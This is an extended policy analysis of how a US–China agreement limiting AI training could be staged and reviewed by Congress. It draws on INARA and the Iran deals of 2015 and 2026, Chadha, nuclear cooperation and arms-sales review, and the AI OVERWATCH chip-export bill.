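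Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue discuss in November?"), from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out a possible agenda for some of the basic work that remains. The governments would first define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. According to the commentary, the arrangement cannot remain a verbal promise. A rule on failures to report would make reporting more like an obligation, even if the text stayed formally non-binding.

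### Starting with promises and moving to binding limits

Governments have turned political commitments into law before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union reached an unwritten understanding to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and a UN General Assembly resolution soon supported it. Four years later the Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding. The United States had already observed the ban for years when the Senate consented to the treaty by 88 votes to none.

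Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects AI diplomacy to take one or two years and to produce several flexible arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty. Technical bodies would compare evaluations under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. The first measures would address dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Later measures might address loss of control over AI.

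MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would instead stop at the first stage, with a modest exchange of technical practices that the governments do not negotiate. They would keep export controls off the agenda, which rules out the central trade in the worked example. This avoids a likely cause of deadlock, since chips already divided the two sides in Geneva, but it leaves the United States with less to offer in exchange for a cap.

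MIRI's draft agreement is far more ambitious, and it too provides for implementation in stages. Some of the sequence follows from the way the cap works. Inspectors cannot check how much computation a training run uses until they know where the chips are, so the governments have to locate and declare their large data centres first. For the worked example, the stages and their legal forms might look like this:

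| Stage | What the governments do | Form | Consent needed in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange lists of large data centres and agree how to measure training computation | Political commitment | None |
| 2 | Arrange trial visits and ask companies to observe a provisional cap | Political commitment and voluntary undertakings | None, unless officials need new money or powers |
| 3 | Make the cap and inspections mandatory and expand chip sales | Binding agreement, with a statute covering companies | Two-thirds of the Senate or both houses, plus the statute |

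Splitting the exchange into stages limits what either side can lose. Suppose the United States promises to sell China a million chips over two years. If it releases 125,000 each quarter after a satisfactory inspection and China breaks the cap after the third delivery, the United States has sold only 375,000 chips. If a new president stops the sales at the same point, China has at least received chips for the period in which it restrained its companies.

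Instalments work less well for the cap itself. Iran needed months or years to rebuild what it had given up, which gave other governments time to respond. A company could break the cap in an afternoon, and it would still have the trained model after the other government retaliated. Inspectors would need to detect preparations for a training run, because a penalty afterwards would not undo the training.

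Progress through the stages can also stall. Three years after agreeing to talk, the United States and China have not publicly completed even the first stage in the table. A president might prefer not to go further, since he can announce each new understanding as a success without asking Congress for anything. Kratsios's warning about drift reflects the opposite worry, that early promises will create pressure for controls the administration does not want.

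### Speed, secrecy and Beijing's doubts

Governments can make political commitments very quickly. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. A treaty would probably have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. But these commitments gave neither side a right to inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its part.

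For AI, speed would help most when the two governments needed a rule before a particular model or weapon was ready. The September understanding took about a week from Bessent's proposal to the announcement. Building the channel has been slower because the technical work still has to be done, even though a political commitment doesn't have to wait for Congress.

A political commitment can also be secret. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they were gone by the following April. Kennedy could not have conceded this publicly without angering allies and Congress. Secrecy could let a president and Xi exchange information about a dangerous model without exposing a company's methods or a security weakness. But companies cannot follow a cap they do not know about, and a later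 president may feel little responsibility for a promise that only his predecessor's advisers had seen.

Beijing has reasons to discount an American promise of this kind. China took part in the JCPOA and saw the United States leave while Iran was complying. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and nothing the two governments had agreed on AI prevented it. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence. If China is learning to do without American chips, the threat of withholding them will give it less reason to keep a bargain, and Beijing will want something more valuable in return for restraining its own companies.

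China itself still often works through political commitments. In Shenzhen, Xi called for concrete action to carry out "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", which is a political standard. A political commitment may be enough for an incident channel, because each government benefits from a warning that keeps it from mistaking a runaway model for an attack, and neither gains much by disconnecting the line. But a government that secretly broke a cap on training could gain a lead while the other held back, so Chinese negotiators would have more reason to ask for inspections, payment in advance, or a commitment that required Congress to act.

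## The Iran review law in 2015 and 2026

Congress can keep some control over the political commitments a president makes. In May 2015, two months before negotiators finished the Iran nuclear deal, it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA). The law delays sanctions relief under any nuclear agreement with Iran so that Congress has time to object. Barack Obama followed its procedure that summer, and his deal survived. In June 2026 Donald Trump sent Congress the text of a new memorandum with Iran, and the Treasury began lifting oil sanctions four days later, long before the review could end.

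Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the original bill, and Obama threatened to veto it. He dropped the threat in April 2015 after Corker and Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed to cut the standard review from 60 days to 30. They also removed a requirement that the president certify that Iran had not supported terrorism against Americans, and asked for regular reports on the subject instead. The committee approved the revised bill by 19 votes to none. The Senate passed it by 98 to 1 on 7 May, and the House followed a week later by 400 to 25.

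Many of the senators who voted for the law had wanted a stronger one. The Senate had earlier voted 57 to 39 against an amendment that would have treated any nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty. Tom Cotton, who had organised the open letter to Iran's leaders, cast the only vote against the law because he thought such a deal should need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### How a review works

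The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to take action. An agreement counts "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not it is legally binding. The definition also includes annexes, side agreements, technical understandings and related agreements made earlier or later. Congress had good reason to define agreements this broadly, because Obama was negotiating a political commitment, which a law limited to treaties and executive agreements would not have covered.

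The president must send the agreement and all related materials to congressional leaders and eight committees within five calendar days of reaching it, along with a report and a certification. In the report, the secretary of state must assess how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance and whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has the access, money and staff it needs. The secretary must assume that Iran could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. In the certification, the president states that the agreement meets American non-proliferation objectives, does not jeopardise the country's security, and ensures that Iran will not use its permitted activities to develop a weapon.

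Congress then has 30 calendar days to hold hearings and vote. The law extended this to 60 days if the agreement arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015, when members would be away from Washington for weeks.

Until the review ends, the president may not waive, suspend, reduce or stop applying statutory sanctions on Iran under the agreement. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the ban continues for 12 days while he decides whether to sign it. If he vetoes the resolution, he must wait another 10 days while Congress tries to override him. On the standard timetable, Iran could wait up to 57 days for sanctions relief.

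If Congress enacts a resolution approving the agreement, the president can lift sanctions at once, as far as existing statutes allow, but if it enacts a resolution of disapproval, he cannot lift them. If Congress enacts neither, he can lift them once the review period ends, so inaction has the same legal result as approval apart from the delay.

A resolution of disapproval would not cancel the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). Congress had written the law to cover statutory sanctions, the part of the bargain it controlled, so the president could still keep any promise that did not involve them.

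The president's duties continue after the review. He must tell Congress about a potentially significant breach within ten days of receiving credible information about it, and decide within another 30 days whether it is material. He must also report on Iran's compliance every 180 days, and decide every 90 days whether he can certify that Iran is fully implementing the agreement and that suspending sanctions is still proportionate and vital to American security.

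Trump made that certification twice in 2017 but refused that October because he judged the sanctions relief out of proportion to what Iran had done in return. His refusal gave the party leaders in either house 60 days to introduce a fast-tracked bill restoring the sanctions, but none of them did.

INARA's fast procedure does not cover resolutions of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service finds no special procedure for them, and the text of the statute supports this. The fast rules, which limit Senate debate to ten hours, apply only to a bill entitled "A bill reinstating statutory sanctions imposed with respect to Iran". Congress can use them only after the president fails to certify compliance or reports a material breach that Iran has not cured. A resolution of disapproval follows the Senate's ordinary rules, so 41 senators can prevent a final vote on it. Some accounts wrongly extend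 the fast procedure to these resolutions, including *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (Misztal 2026), a paper for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), and *Policy Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tough terms for Iran.

### Why the president can veto an objection

Congress used to write laws that let one or both houses overrule the executive branch by a vote, without sending anything to the president. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as the legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge allowed him to remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute let the House overrule such decisions, and it passed a resolution cancelling the ones for Chadha and five other people.

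The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House had acted unconstitutionally. The House's resolution changed Chadha's legal rights, which made it legislation, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling threatened. He argued that the legislative veto let Congress delegate power without losing control over its use.

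A resolution of disapproval under INARA would take away the president's power under earlier statutes to waive sanctions. After *Chadha*, Congress can do that only by passing a new law. INARA therefore provides for a joint resolution, which has the same force as a bill and which the president can veto.

Congress has kept one older provision that lets it act without the president's signature, and it used it during the 2026 war with Iran. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, both houses can direct the president to end hostilities by concurrent resolution. The House passed one on 3 June, and the Senate agreed to it on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Most lawyers think that *Chadha* deprives such a resolution of legal force. American forces struck hundreds of Iranian targets from 7 July onwards, according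 to the text of a later resolution from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

When Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, a presidential veto usually blocks it. In 2019 both houses passed three joint resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate's override votes fell well short of two-thirds.

### The Senate arithmetic, reversed

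A treaty fails if 34 of 100 senators oppose it, whereas an agreement under INARA survives if 34 support it, because 34 votes are enough to sustain the president's veto of a resolution of disapproval. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that those who support the agreement vote to protect it at every stage.

| Senators who support the agreement | As an Article II treaty | Under INARA |
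|---|---|---|
| 67 or more | The Senate consents | Sanctions relief goes ahead |
| 41 to 66 | It fails | Opponents cannot end debate on a resolution of disapproval, so relief goes ahead |
| 34 to 40 | It fails | The Senate can pass the resolution but cannot override a veto, so relief goes ahead |
| 33 or fewer | It fails | Congress can block relief if two-thirds of the House also votes to override the veto |

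In the House, 146 of 435 members can also sustain a veto, even if every senator votes to override it. A president can therefore carry out a reviewed agreement that most members of both houses oppose.

### The vote on the 2015 deal

Obama's administration sent the nuclear deal to Congress on 19 July 2015, five days after negotiators finished it. The negotiators had missed the date for a 30-day review, so Congress had until 17 September. All 54 Republican senators opposed the deal. On 2 September Barbara Mikulski of Maryland became the 34th senator to support it, which gave Obama enough votes to sustain a veto. More Democrats declared their support over the following week, so he no longer needed a veto.

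On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 required. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Cardin, joined the Republicans. Supporters of the deal blocked the resolution again on 15 and 17 September, and the review period ended without a final vote.

Forty-two senators had protected the deal, one more than needed to block the resolution of disapproval and 25 fewer than a treaty would have required. If INARA had limited debate on disapproval to ten hours, as it does for a bill restoring sanctions, 58 votes would have been enough to pass the resolution in the Senate. The deal would still have survived, but Obama would have had to veto a measure that majorities in both houses had supported.

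The House never voted on a resolution of disapproval. Some Republicans argued that the review period had not begun, because Obama had not sent Congress the separate arrangements between Iran and the IAEA on inspecting past nuclear work. The administration replied that it did not have copies. On 10 September the House voted 245 to 186 for a resolution declaring that Obama had not complied with INARA. The next day it voted 269 to 162 against a bill to approve the deal. It also passed a bill, by 247 to 186, to prevent Obama from lifting sanctions for the rest of his term, but the Senate did not pass it. Obama treated the review as complete and went ahead with the deal.

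The dispute over the missing documents exposed a gap in INARA. The law requires the president to send everything within five days, but does not specify who decides whether he has done so or what happens if he has not.

### The memorandum of June 2026

INARA has no expiry date, so it remained in force after Trump left the 2015 deal. It became important again during the war that began on 28 February 2026. The United States and Iran declared a ceasefire in April, although some fighting continued. On 14 June Pakistan's prime minister announced that the two countries had agreed on a memorandum of understanding (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

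The three-page, 14-point memorandum declared an end to the war and began 60 days of talks on a final agreement. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and promised to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. The two governments would decide later what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, but at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.

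In return, the United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade immediately, and to impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region during the talks. It also promised Treasury waivers for Iranian oil exports as soon as both governments signed. This promise conflicted with INARA, under which the president would have to wait at least 30 days after sending Congress the text before issuing them.

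Members of both parties raised the issue before the waivers appeared. On 15 June, Republican and Democratic senators called for a review, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Two days later, three senior House Democrats, Meeks, Smith and Himes, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask when the administration would comply with INARA. Rubio had voted for the law as a senator and had told Congress in 2025 that it had a right to weigh in on any deal with Iran.

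| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Pakistan announces the agreement; Vice President JD Vance says that both sides have signed it electronically |
| 17 June | Trump signs the memorandum |
| 18 June | The White House sends Congress the text |
| 22 June | The Treasury issues a licence for Iranian oil sales |
| 7 July | The Treasury revokes the licence, and the United States begins new waves of strikes on Iran |
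| 17 July | The time allowed for winding down oil transactions runs out |
| 18 July | The 30-day review ends, counting from 18 June |

Sources differ slightly on some of these dates. FDD Action puts the signing on 18 June. The law firm Foley & Lardner and the Treasury's notice of revocation date the licence 21 June, while most other accounts give 22 June. The differences do not affect the legal question, because both licence dates fall within the review period.

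Trump had said that he liked the idea of sending the memorandum to Congress, and Arab News' *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that members received the text on 18 June. The White House therefore met the five-day deadline for the text, which was 19 June if the two governments reached agreement when they signed electronically, or 22 June if they reached it when Trump signed in person.

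The White House appears not to have sent the rest of what INARA requires. The International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, by the law professor Orde Kittrie, finds no sign of the verification report or the president's certification. The White House apparently didn't send the side arrangements either. Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some written and some oral, and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a letter inviting the IAEA to inspect Iranian sites.

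The missing documents would have been awkward to write. The memorandum contained no verification system for the secretary of state to assess, apart from a mention of IAEA supervision of Iran's uranium dilution. Misztal doubted that the president could honestly certify that the memorandum met American non-proliferation objectives, because it set no detailed limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Kittrie suggested that a certification would probably have to describe it as a step towards a final agreement that would meet the standard.

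The Treasury's licence allowed Iran to produce, ship and sell oil for 60 days. It also permitted dollar payments to the Iranian government, including its central bank. In *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called this permission unprecedented in recent sanctions relief. FDD estimated that the licence released 67 million barrels of unsold oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion, and valued restored exports at up to $135 million a day.

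### Did INARA forbid the licence?

Vance said the administration was "quite confident" that it could temporarily lift the sanctions without asking Congress, citing an unpublished Justice Department opinion. Outside lawyers have had to guess at the opinion's reasoning, and those who have written most fully about the licence think it was unlawful.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the case was fairly simple in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, published before the Treasury issued the licence. He reasoned that the memorandum was an agreement under INARA because Iran had made promises about its nuclear programme and the United States had promised to act. In his view, the law therefore barred the president from providing sanctions relief until the review ended.

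It is unclear whether the memorandum was legally binding. Hollis noted that it used binding words such as "undertake" and "agree" but lacked the usual final provisions on when an agreement takes effect and how the parties can amend or end it. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether INARA applies, because the law's definition of an agreement includes non-binding ones.

The administration's best defence may be that the memorandum mostly postponed the nuclear questions. Before the text was public, the Congressional Research Service thought it plausible that a mere promise to negotiate nuclear limits, an "agreement to agree", would not be sufficiently related to Iran's nuclear programme. The same might be true of an agreement whose nuclear obligations nobody could verify. Goldsmith answers that Iran also made promises that applied immediately, including one to leave its programme unchanged during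 the talks.

Goldsmith's argument is stronger. The law explicitly covers preliminary understandings and related agreements. If an agreement were exempt from review because nobody could verify its terms, Congress could review a strict agreement with inspections but not a vague one without them, which would make little sense in a law that requires a report on verification.

Goldsmith considered several other defences:

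- **INARA applied only to the 2015 deal.** Some provisions do mention the interim arrangement that was in force that year. But the main duties fall on "the President" and apply to any nuclear agreement with Iran.
- **The freeze begins only if the president submits the agreement.** The law ties the freeze to the periods it sets for transmission and review, and it prohibits relief before transmission as well. A president who sent nothing would otherwise gain from breaking the law.
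- **The law interferes with the president's power over diplomacy.** The Supreme Court has recognised his special role in communicating with foreign governments. Goldsmith knew of no decision that lets him use a power Congress gave him while ignoring the conditions attached to it.

The argument about diplomacy is especially weak for sanctions. INARA restricts the president's use of sanctions waivers that Congress created, but he can still talk to Iran and sign an agreement. If he used the waivers despite the restriction, he would, in Justice Jackson's terms, be acting against the will of Congress on a subject that the Constitution largely assigns to Congress.

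The administration could also have argued that the licence did not relieve "statutory sanctions", a term INARA leaves undefined. Presidents have imposed some sanctions on Iran under their general emergency powers and can usually lift those without a specific waiver. But this argument would not have covered the whole licence. FDD identified oil sanctions in two statutes that the administration had not formally suspended and apparently did not intend to enforce while the licence lasted. INARA also prohibits a president from "refrain[ing] from applying" statutory sanctions under an agreement, so non-enforcement would not avoid the freeze.

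If INARA did apply, the missing documents make it unclear when the freeze should have ended. The special 60-day rule for 2015 mentions the transmission of "all materials required", while the standard 30-day rule refers only to the transmission of an agreement under the law. Sending the memorandum alone may therefore have started the 30 days. Another reading, which House Republicans adopted in 2015, is that the review period does not start until Congress has everything. On that reading, Trump could not have lifted the sanctions even after 18 July.

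### Congress, the courts and the end of the licence

Goldsmith expected neither Congress nor the courts to enforce the law. The executive branch could act on its own reading of the law, and others would then have to stop it. No resolution of disapproval appears to have reached a vote in either house.

The votes on the war suggest how far opponents of the memorandum might have fallen short of the majorities needed to override a veto. The June resolution to end the fighting won 50 votes in the Senate. On 23 July the Senate voted 49 to 47 not to advance another resolution (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate blocks resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). On 24 September it voted 50 to 49 to reject one that the House had passed (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). Senators who wanted to end the war were also unlikely to support a resolution against the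 memorandum, which was meant to end it. The memorandum's critics included Republicans who thought its terms too generous and Democrats who objected mainly to Trump's disregard for the review.

Before any judge considered INARA, a plaintiff would have needed standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. Members of Congress rarely meet this test. A company that competed with Iranian oil sellers might have lost money, but it would have needed to prove that the licence caused the loss. Goldsmith thought a contract dispute might offer a better chance, if one side argued that a deal for Iranian oil was illegal under INARA, but he was unsure whether such a dispute would arise.

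Goldsmith also cited INARA's supposed fast procedure for disapproval as a reason for courts to leave the matter to Congress. INARA has no such procedure, which weakens this argument. The other problems with standing would remain.

The administration ended the licence itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *OFAC Temporarily Authorizes Certain Iranian Oil Transactions* that the Treasury revoked it on 7 July and gave companies ten days to finish existing transactions. Any payment to a sanctioned person during that time had to go into a blocked account in the United States. The Arab Center Washington DC's *Washington Policy Weekly* reported that month that Trump had declared the memorandum "over". The revocation would probably have made a lawsuit over the licence pointless, because no sanctions relief remained for a judge to stop.

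The licence had lasted about sixteen days. At the upper end of FDD's estimate, Iran could have earned roughly $2 billion from restored exports in that time, plus whatever it made from selling the stranded oil. The Treasury's revocation stopped later sales but could not undo payments Iran had already received. The freeze is meant to prevent this, because a vote of disapproval does little good once the other government has been paid.

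Even full compliance with INARA would have left Trump free to carry out much of the memorandum. He could have lifted the naval blockade on the first day, since a blockade is not a statutory sanction, and he could have kept additional forces out of the region. Congress designed INARA for a deal that exchanged nuclear limits for sanctions relief, but the 2026 memorandum also covered a ceasefire and the movements of American forces.

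### Comply, repeal or require a treaty

People who agreed that INARA covered the memorandum still disagreed about what Congress should do. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, agreed with Goldsmith that the law prohibited the oil waivers for about 35 days. In Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, she called on Congress to repeal the law, or at least to allow sanctions relief during the review. Otherwise, she argued, a president would have to either risk losing the chance to end a war or damage the rule of law by ignoring INARA.

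Her case is strongest when a delay could cost lives. Negotiators can rarely ask both sides of a war to wait five weeks while a legislature holds hearings. She also argued that Congress had passed INARA to kill Obama's deal, and that the law had weakened the American negotiating position without producing much serious oversight. She saw a good opportunity to repeal it in 2026 because Trump's party controlled both houses.

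But under INARA, a resolution approving the agreement ends the freeze immediately. Trump could have asked for one, and Democrats who wanted to end the war would have found it hard to refuse. He would have needed 60 senators to end debate, and could have failed. Early relief did not save the memorandum. Iran received the licence within days, but the United States was bombing it again less than three weeks after Trump signed.

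Misztal thought INARA too weak. He expected the memorandum to survive the review because opponents could not win two-thirds of both houses. He said that JINSA had long wanted Congress to require a treaty for any nuclear deal with Iran. In the meantime, he proposed an emergency law to restrict the president's power to waive sanctions. He pointed to a 2017 statute that lets Congress review certain waivers of sanctions on Russia, and suggested a stronger version under which no waiver for Iran could take effect until Congress approved it.

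A treaty requirement would have given opponents more power. The 2015 deal had 42 supporters in the Senate, and the 2026 memorandum had critics in both parties, so both would have had little chance of winning 67 votes. That is a reason to adopt the requirement for those who regard most deals with Iran as dangerous, but to others it would mean that presidents could offer Iran almost nothing. Congress would also probably have to override a veto to enact the requirement, which takes the same two-thirds majorities that opponents of the memorandum could not assemble.

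Misztal saw some value in a review that could not stop an agreement. Hearings and votes would reveal the memorandum's weaknesses and force members of Congress to take a position on it. He believed that the 2015 review had done this, and that the bipartisan majority against Obama's deal had helped prepare for Trump's withdrawal three years later. If he is right, a review that fails to block an agreement can still shorten its life, because the next president from the other political party can see how much opposition to the agreement he can count on.

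Hollis and Kittrie, two former State Department lawyers, asked for less in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026). They disagreed about Iran policy but agreed that the administration had to comply with INARA or explain why it did not apply. An explanation would have shown Congress whether the Justice Department relied on the wording of the statute, which Congress could amend, or on the Constitution, which it could not. Members would not have had to decide whether the memorandum was a good one.

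The weakness of their proposal is that INARA gives Congress no way to compel an explanation. Members could have held up nominations or restricted funding until they received one, but only if most of the majority party had turned against its own president. Unless the Justice Department withdraws the opinion, a later administration could rely on it to lift sanctions under another agreement with Iran, again without publishing it.

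## What a review law for AI limits would need

A review law gives Congress power only if the law can hold something back during the review. INARA freezes sanctions relief, which the United States grants under statutes that Congress wrote. If a president promised China that American developers would train smaller models, the United States would be giving up an activity, so there would be no benefit to freeze. Congress could hardly order companies to keep training larger models while it decided whether to object.

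In the worked example, Congress could freeze the easing of export controls on chips. The president's power over these exports comes from statutes, mainly the Export Control Reform Act, so Congress can bar the Commerce Department from licensing extra sales to China until a review ends. China would presumably hold back its own cap in the meantime. But Congress could not use this method if the agreement did not ease chip controls. For example, the mutual pause that 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to consider in September would not require the United States to send China anything.

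Congress could also freeze money for inspections, but the sums would be small compared with the value of the chips, and an administration could begin with existing staff. For limits imposed on companies by regulation, a review would matter only if Congress had earlier passed a general law letting a regulator limit training, and a president wanted to use that law to carry out a deal with China. Without such a law, the president would need a new statute to impose the cap, which already requires Congress's consent.

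### Nuclear cooperation and the 1985 agreement with China

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country unless the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the non-proliferation conditions for these agreements. The president sends each agreement to Congress, which has 90 days in session to consider it. If the agreement meets the conditions, it takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president has exempted it from any condition, it needs a resolution of approval.

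A three-month review can take much longer if it counts only days when Congress is in session. Barack Obama submitted an agreement with Russia in May 2010, and the review did not end until December.

Congress has never enacted a resolution disapproving one of these agreements, but it delayed the benefits of the first one with China for more than 12 years. American and Chinese negotiators initialled the text in April 1984. The Reagan administration waited until July 1985 to sign it because of concern that China was helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. The agreement left the two governments to work out the details of verification later, through "mutually acceptable arrangements" for visits and exchanges of information.

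The administration said the agreement met the legal conditions, so it could have taken effect without a vote. But in December 1985 Congress passed a joint resolution that approved the agreement and restricted exports under it. American companies could not ship nuclear equipment to China until the president certified that the visits and exchanges would effectively confine the equipment to peaceful uses, and that China was not violating a non-proliferation provision of American law. Exporters then had to wait another 30 days of congressional session.

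Neither Ronald Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. After the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress passed a separate law suspending nuclear cooperation. Bill Clinton certified in January 1998, and exports became possible that March. By then China had bought reactors from France and Canada.

Congress could do the same with chips, approving a cap on training but withholding the chips until the president certified that the inspections worked. The 1985 case is also a warning to Chinese negotiators that they could win Congress's approval and still wait years for what the United States had promised. If China learned to make good enough chips during the delay, the American offer would lose much of its value.

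### Arms sales

The president must notify Congress before approving a major arms sale, then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. The sale goes ahead unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) counts about 300 such resolutions introduced, none of which blocked a sale. Unlike INARA, the arms sales law limits Senate debate on these resolutions, so a simple majority can pass one. The difficulty is overriding a presidential veto. A president can also skip the review by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale.

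Congress has more influence than the formal record shows. In 1986 Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from a sale to Saudi Arabia to win support for his veto, which the Senate sustained by one vote.

Most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department consults the relevant committees confidentially, typically for 20 to 40 days, and generally holds back a sale if the chair or senior minority member of one of them objects. Khawam considers this consultation the more important part of the process, but it depends on goodwill. In February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel despite a committee's hold, which Congress had no legal way to enforce.

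Early consultation would suit AI limits because members of Congress could object before negotiators settled the text, and officials could discuss companies' secrets in private. But it would help least with a president who wanted to avoid Congress altogether.

### The 2017 review of Russia sanctions relief

The 2017 law that Misztal cited as a possible model for Iran applies to sanctions relief whether or not the relief is part of an agreement. As enacted, it required the president to report to Congress before ending certain sanctions on Russia, waiving them for a particular person, or issuing a licence that would significantly change American policy. He then had to wait 30 days, or 60 in late summer, and the relief went ahead if Congress enacted nothing.

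Congress nearly passed a resolution of disapproval in January 2019. The Treasury had announced it would lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal and two related firms after the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska agreed to reduce his control of them. In the Senate, 57 members voted to end debate on the resolution, three short of the 60 required. The House voted against the relief the next day by 362 to 53, but the Treasury lifted the sanctions later that month.

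| Review | What triggers it | Waiting period | Result if Congress does nothing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation | The president submits an agreement | 90 days of session | It takes effect if it meets the statutory conditions | No disapproval enacted; conditions delayed exports to China until 1998 |
| Arms sales | A proposed major sale | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | The sale goes ahead | About 300 resolutions, none of which blocked a sale |
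| Russia sanctions (2017) | Certain kinds of sanctions relief | 30 days, or 60 in late summer | The relief goes ahead | The 2019 attempt failed in the Senate |

A trigger based on actions would be useful for AI because the understandings between Washington and Beijing are hard to define. If Congress reviewed every significant easing of chip controls for China, a president could not avoid the review by saying he and Xi had only talked.

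### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress may soon adopt a trigger of this kind. The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a version of arms sales review to chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Its sponsor, the committee's Republican chairman Brian Mast, opposed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

Mast offered a version in June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), published by the House Rules Committee, would require the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to sell China the most powerful data-centre chips. For less powerful chips, including the H200, the department would have to send Congress each proposed licence and wait 30 days before issuing it, or 60 days if it sent the licence between 10 July and 7 September.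 Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days.

That deadline would be very hard to meet. Unlike INARA, Mast's text allows no extra time for a veto, so Congress would have to pass the resolution and override the veto within the same 30 days. The late summer rule lengthens the wait for a licence but not the deadline for the resolution. The new section also creates no fast-track procedure, so 41 senators could prevent a vote.

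The certifications could be a greater obstacle to a deal with China than the resolution. For every licence, the department would have to certify that the buyer would not support China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. In the worked example, the United States might sell China a million extra chips, and an honest official would struggle to certify that this would not harm the American lead. The deal could therefore fail without any vote in Congress.

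The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same certifications and the same wait, but it is weaker in one respect, because its rules on the waiting period do not provide for a resolution of disapproval. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the bill in April with five co-sponsors from both parties, and by July he had secured a place for it in the Senate's defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes that version as banning exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months and requiring different certifications for the rest, on American supply, the rules on who may use the chips, and remote access.

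*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Republicans had agreed to include chip measures in a large amendment, but that the bill would have to wait until after the elections.

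On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the measures needed to enter the final bill. The agreed package would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the measures are not law.

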